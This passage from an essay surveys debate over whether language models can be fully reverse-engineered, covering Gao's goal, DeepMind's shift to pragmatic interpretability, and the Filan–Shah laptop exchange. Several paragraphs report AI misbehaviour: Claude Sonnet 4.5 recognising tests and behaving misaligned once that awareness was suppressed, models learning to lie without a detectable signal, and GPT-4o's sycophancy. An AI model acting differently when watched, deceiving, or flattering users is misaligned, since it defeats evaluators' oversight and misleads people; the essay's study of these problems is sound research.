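A score of zero is hard to interpret. A test that gives no credit for partial success can't distinguish a nearly adequate method from a hopeless one, and every method would also score zero if the goal were impossible. Gao concedes that it may be impossible, but thinks the benefit of success would be large enough to justify trying.

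### What "full" would have to mean

A commenter on Gao's post doubts that any version of the goal is both full and attainable. One version would require a particular person to be able to answer any question about the model without delegating the work to another system. The commenter objects that the world is very detailed, models inherit a lot of this detail, and no human can hold all of it.

This is close to Lillicrap and Kording's argument about balloons, and it has the same weakness, since people can look details up when they need them. Someone who shares Gao's goal could therefore set a weaker standard, under which a person has plenty of time and looks up only the details that a question requires, as an engineer does with a large program.

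The commenter thinks this fails too, because to be certain of an answer, the person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. That would require examining all the detail they had hoped to ignore.

That leaves answers that are well supported but not certain. The commenter used to be more optimistic about these, but now thinks that self-repair and negative heads make them hard to get in practice. Both occur in GPT-2 small, which has backup name movers and negative name movers. The commenter also asks why anyone would still call the goal ambitious if uncertain answers are enough.

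### Ruling out hidden structure

The strength of the hidden-structure argument depends on the question. Someone who wants to know why Llama 2 continued the sentence about the trophy with "big" rather than "small" has a limited number of places to look. The last token's final state is the sum of its starting row and 80 lists of numbers, and a person can calculate how much each list added to the lead of "big" over "small". Suppose the lead is 3, the lists that the person can explain add up to 2.9, and none of the others changed the lead by more than 0.01. Whatever the other lists are for, they made almost no difference here. The person would then have to do the same for the components that produced the important lists, and so on back to the input. This is a lot of work, but it doesn't require knowing what the rest of the model does with other texts.

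A good explanation should also predict what the model would have written if the sentence had been slightly different. Components that had no effect on the original output may affect the new one, but a person can at least test a few hundred variants.

The argument is much stronger for questions about every possible input. A model might contain a rule that applies only after one particular phrase of 20 tokens. There are about 10⁹⁰ phrases of that length, so testing would almost certainly miss that phrase, and the components that implement the rule might look useless in every experiment.

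Even so, a person can sometimes know that a component can't change a model's answer without understanding that component. Suppose the explained parts of a model give the right answer a lead of 3, and each of 100 unexplained parts can change that lead by at most 0.02. Together they can change it by at most 2, so the right answer stays ahead. Engineers use the same reasoning when they add a safety margin for flaws they can't see.

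The commenter is therefore wrong that certainty always requires containing all the detail. But nobody has found bounds this tight for a language model, and worst-case bounds were often far too loose even for the tiny networks that Gross and colleagues studied. In practice, someone studying Llama 2 has to settle for answers that are probably right.

Another commenter on Gao's post, a mathematician, suggests a possible outcome between success and failure, in which every small region of the possible inputs has its own good explanation but no single explanation covers them all. Similarly, flat maps of cities can be accurate, but a flat map of the whole Earth always distorts something. Most travellers manage with an atlas, and a collection of explanations for legal texts, Python code and so on might be good enough too, provided people could tell when an input belonged to none of them.

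The commenter who raised the hidden-structure problem still likes most of the ambitious projects, partly because their results seem more likely to apply to future models. The commenter mainly objects to setting a goal that is probably impossible.

Another commenter defends the goal by arguing that less demanding methods are limited. These methods often look for a signal, such as a pattern of activations that accompanies lying. If developers then favour models in which the signal is weaker, they may end up with models that lie without producing it. People who understood why the model lied could correct the cause. This commenter considers a research programme promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of work by AI.

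### Google DeepMind's change of course

Neel Nanda, who worked out the addition network's algorithm with his colleagues, heads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In 2025 the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to more practical goals. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, calls the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

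Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) lists the obstacles to full understanding. Self-repair makes ablation experiments hard to interpret, and superposition is especially hard to deal with when features extend across several layers. Dictionaries of features still don't reproduce a model's activations accurately. Larger dictionaries capture concepts that smaller ones left in their errors, so the errors aren't just noise. Models designed to be readable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace frontier models.

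Newer models add another difficulty because they may write thousands of tokens of reasoning, search the web and run programs before they answer. They also usually pick each token partly at random. Explaining an answer means explaining a long chain of forward passes and everything the tools returned.

The team thinks that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also improve performance. It also thinks researchers have succeeded in understanding the legible structure but made little progress on the rules of thumb. ARC's partial account of the 432-parameter network fits this description. If the team is right, a person could learn the main reasons for much of what Llama 2 does without ever being able to explain all of it.

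The Google DeepMind team's main example of useful partial understanding comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions, the rate was 0 percent, but the model had become good at recognising tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a simple remedy. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations on one prompt about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. The subtraction itself might have caused some of this behaviour, though Google DeepMind doubts it.

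The example meets only the easiest standard of understanding, and it isn't evidence that a fuller account is out of reach. The team's own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024, is better evidence of that. For months, they measured how accurately the features reproduced the activations, without knowing what a lower error would allow anyone to do. When they moved on to practical tasks, they predicted that a classifier built from readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features were good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

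Some people think the team gave up too easily. One commenter on the announcement argued that nobody can predict the uses of the most important discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that studying a model's internals takes extra effort, and that researchers then compare the results with those of methods that don't look inside. Under that comparison, the work that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding.

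Google DeepMind grants that undirected curiosity may lead to the biggest breakthroughs and wants some researchers to keep following it. But it says practical tasks can test understanding directly. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model deceives people could predict a small change to the prompt that would stop it. The team answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether it is just giving up. It has given up on complete reverse-engineering, but it doesn't rule out that others could succeed with more time. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* similarly recommends aiming for the best available odds of catching deception rather than near-certainty.

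### Broader scepticism and Potts's replies

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further than Google DeepMind in "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability" (2025). They argue that people usually can't explain a complex system by starting from its smallest parts, and they doubt that anyone could compress a very large model into an explanation short enough to grasp. They would start instead with higher-level patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty. The difference that Anthropic subtracted from Sonnet 4.5's activations is such a pattern. It was clearly useful, but it doesn't explain how the model recognises a test.

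Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to sceptics, including those who say that the best models will always be impossible to interpret, or that faithful explanations of complex systems become too complex to be useful. Potts answers that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and that biologists aren't discouraged from trying to understand living things.

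Researchers have better access to a model than biologists have to an organism. Anyone can record everything in Llama 2, restart it from exactly the same state and change one thing, which no biologist can do with a cell. However, biologists don't expect one person to understand everything about an organism, so the comparison with biology supports the possibility of partially understanding a model more than that of fully understanding it.

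Potts also rejects the claim that interpretability has produced nothing useful, pointing out that the discovery of induction heads helped researchers improve state space models, a rival to the transformer. But he concedes that interpretability hasn't yet done much for safety. When OpenAI's model GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed the model's circuits to do this. This counts against the usefulness of current methods but has little bearing on whether understanding is possible.

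### Whether anyone understands a laptop

People may be able to understand a model as they understand other complicated machines, with different people responsible for different parts. Filan (2020) proposed in *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* that developers should understand an AI system's mechanisms well enough to tell, before releasing it, whether it could and might try to cause human extinction. Rohin Shah replied that this seemed incredibly difficult. He didn't think he understood even a laptop at that level, despite a lot of training in computer science. Engineers design laptops to be understandable and teachers have put great effort into explaining them, but neither is true of neural networks.

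Filan answered that only the developers need this understanding and that, as far as he knew, such an understanding of laptops was possible. Shah said he would be shocked if anyone could follow how a laptop loads a website all the way down to its gates, the tiny circuits that do its logic.

Another participant pointed out that people try to understand complex systems even though almost nobody understands one all at once. Filan agreed that no single person needs to understand every part. Someone has to understand each intermediate part almost completely, and someone has to understand how the parts combine. Nobody has to track each faulty gate, because assuming that gates fail at random at a uniform rate is accurate enough. Shah then withdrew the example, saying he had meant it to show that this kind of understanding is hard, not that one person must have all of it.

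They still disagreed about the cost. Shah estimated that training an image classifier cost about $50, and that researchers had spent around ten person-years trying to understand one. At $250,000 per person-year, that is $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training. The ratio is high partly because the classifier cost so little to train, and Shah expected later efforts to cost less. Filan used published trends to estimate that training costs grow roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 1.6, so a model with ten times as many parameters costs about 40 times as much to train. The effort of understanding it could then also grow 40-fold without becoming a larger share of the total, but nobody has measured how fast that effort grows.

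Google DeepMind later credited Shah with having been right about many of its points well before the team was.

### Parts that nobody designed

The comparison with a laptop is right that specialists can divide up the work of understanding a system. The people who design a processor don't need to know how a browser works, but together with the browser's programmers, they can find out why a page won't load. A team could divide up Llama 2 in the same way if the model had parts that specialists could understand separately.

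The comparison also shows that small components needn't mean anything on their own. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, Paul Christiano gives the example of a transistor in his computer. It may be used for spreadsheets, games and emails, so it makes little sense to ask which of them it stands for. People understand computers anyway. Christiano expects many neurons to be complicated messes that a person can understand only one aspect of at a time. He still thinks researchers can aim to write algorithms that they fully understand and that perform as well as the network. Whether this is feasible may depend on whether people can build structures of any complexity from parts they understand, while also understanding how the parts fit together.

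The engineers who designed a laptop divided it into parts, decided what each part would do, and specified its interface, the agreed form in which it exchanges information with other parts. A programmer can replace one sorting routine with another because the rest of the program relies only on getting a sorted list. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes language models as "grown, not built", and nobody designed interfaces between the mechanisms that training produced in Llama 2. Each of its 80 attention and MLP parts can read anything that earlier parts wrote into a token's state. That makes 3,160 pairs in which the later part might depend on the earlier one, and there is no manual showing which pairs are dependent or what they exchange. Self-repair makes it harder still to study a part in isolation.

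Developers could avoid this by training small modules, understanding them and combining them into larger ones. Shah thought this would put them at a serious disadvantage against competitors who train everything at once. Filan was researching ways to make ordinary training produce networks with clearer modules. Shah also doubted that people's descriptions of the modules would be exact enough, since programmers write bugs even when they understand every line of their own code. Filan suggested retraining a module until it fits its description better, which would make the network more like one that people had designed.

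In 2021, Christiano thought researchers should try to understand small pieces deeply before worrying about scale. He expected them to learn general lessons, and thought software could eventually repeat the steps a person takes. He would reconsider if researchers had explained many small circuits and the work wasn't getting easier. Since then, Gao and colleagues have found circuits that are quick to explain, but in models trained to be readable. Google DeepMind's team is disappointed with the progress on ordinary models.

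### Ignorance and the matrices

Some people on the forum LessWrong object to calling a model's parameters inscrutable. They argue that the word describes the observer's ignorance rather than a property of the parameters. Kepler found his laws using Tycho Brahe's vast tables of observations, though an astronomer in 1600 might have looked at the same tables and called the movements of the heavens inscrutable. On this view, any program that predicted human text as well as a language model does would be hard to understand, whether or not it used matrices, because it would have to represent so much of the world.

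However, a few short laws describe the planetary movements recorded in Brahe's tables, while Llama 2's parameters may be more like a record of coin tosses, which no short law describes. Even if an explanation exists, it could be too long for any human to learn.

The network's structure adds its own difficulties, such as superposition. If skilled programmers wrote a chatbot by hand, with a chess engine, an algebra package and an enormous list of facts, nobody could remember the whole program, but a person could find any part of it and understand what that part did. If someone changed "penguins live in Antarctica" to "penguins live in Canada", penguins would turn up in its poems about Canada and disappear from its poems about Antarctica. Such a program could hold as much knowledge as Llama 2 and be far easier to comprehend. But nobody has managed to write one that handles language nearly as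 well, perhaps because much of what a language model learns doesn't divide up so neatly.
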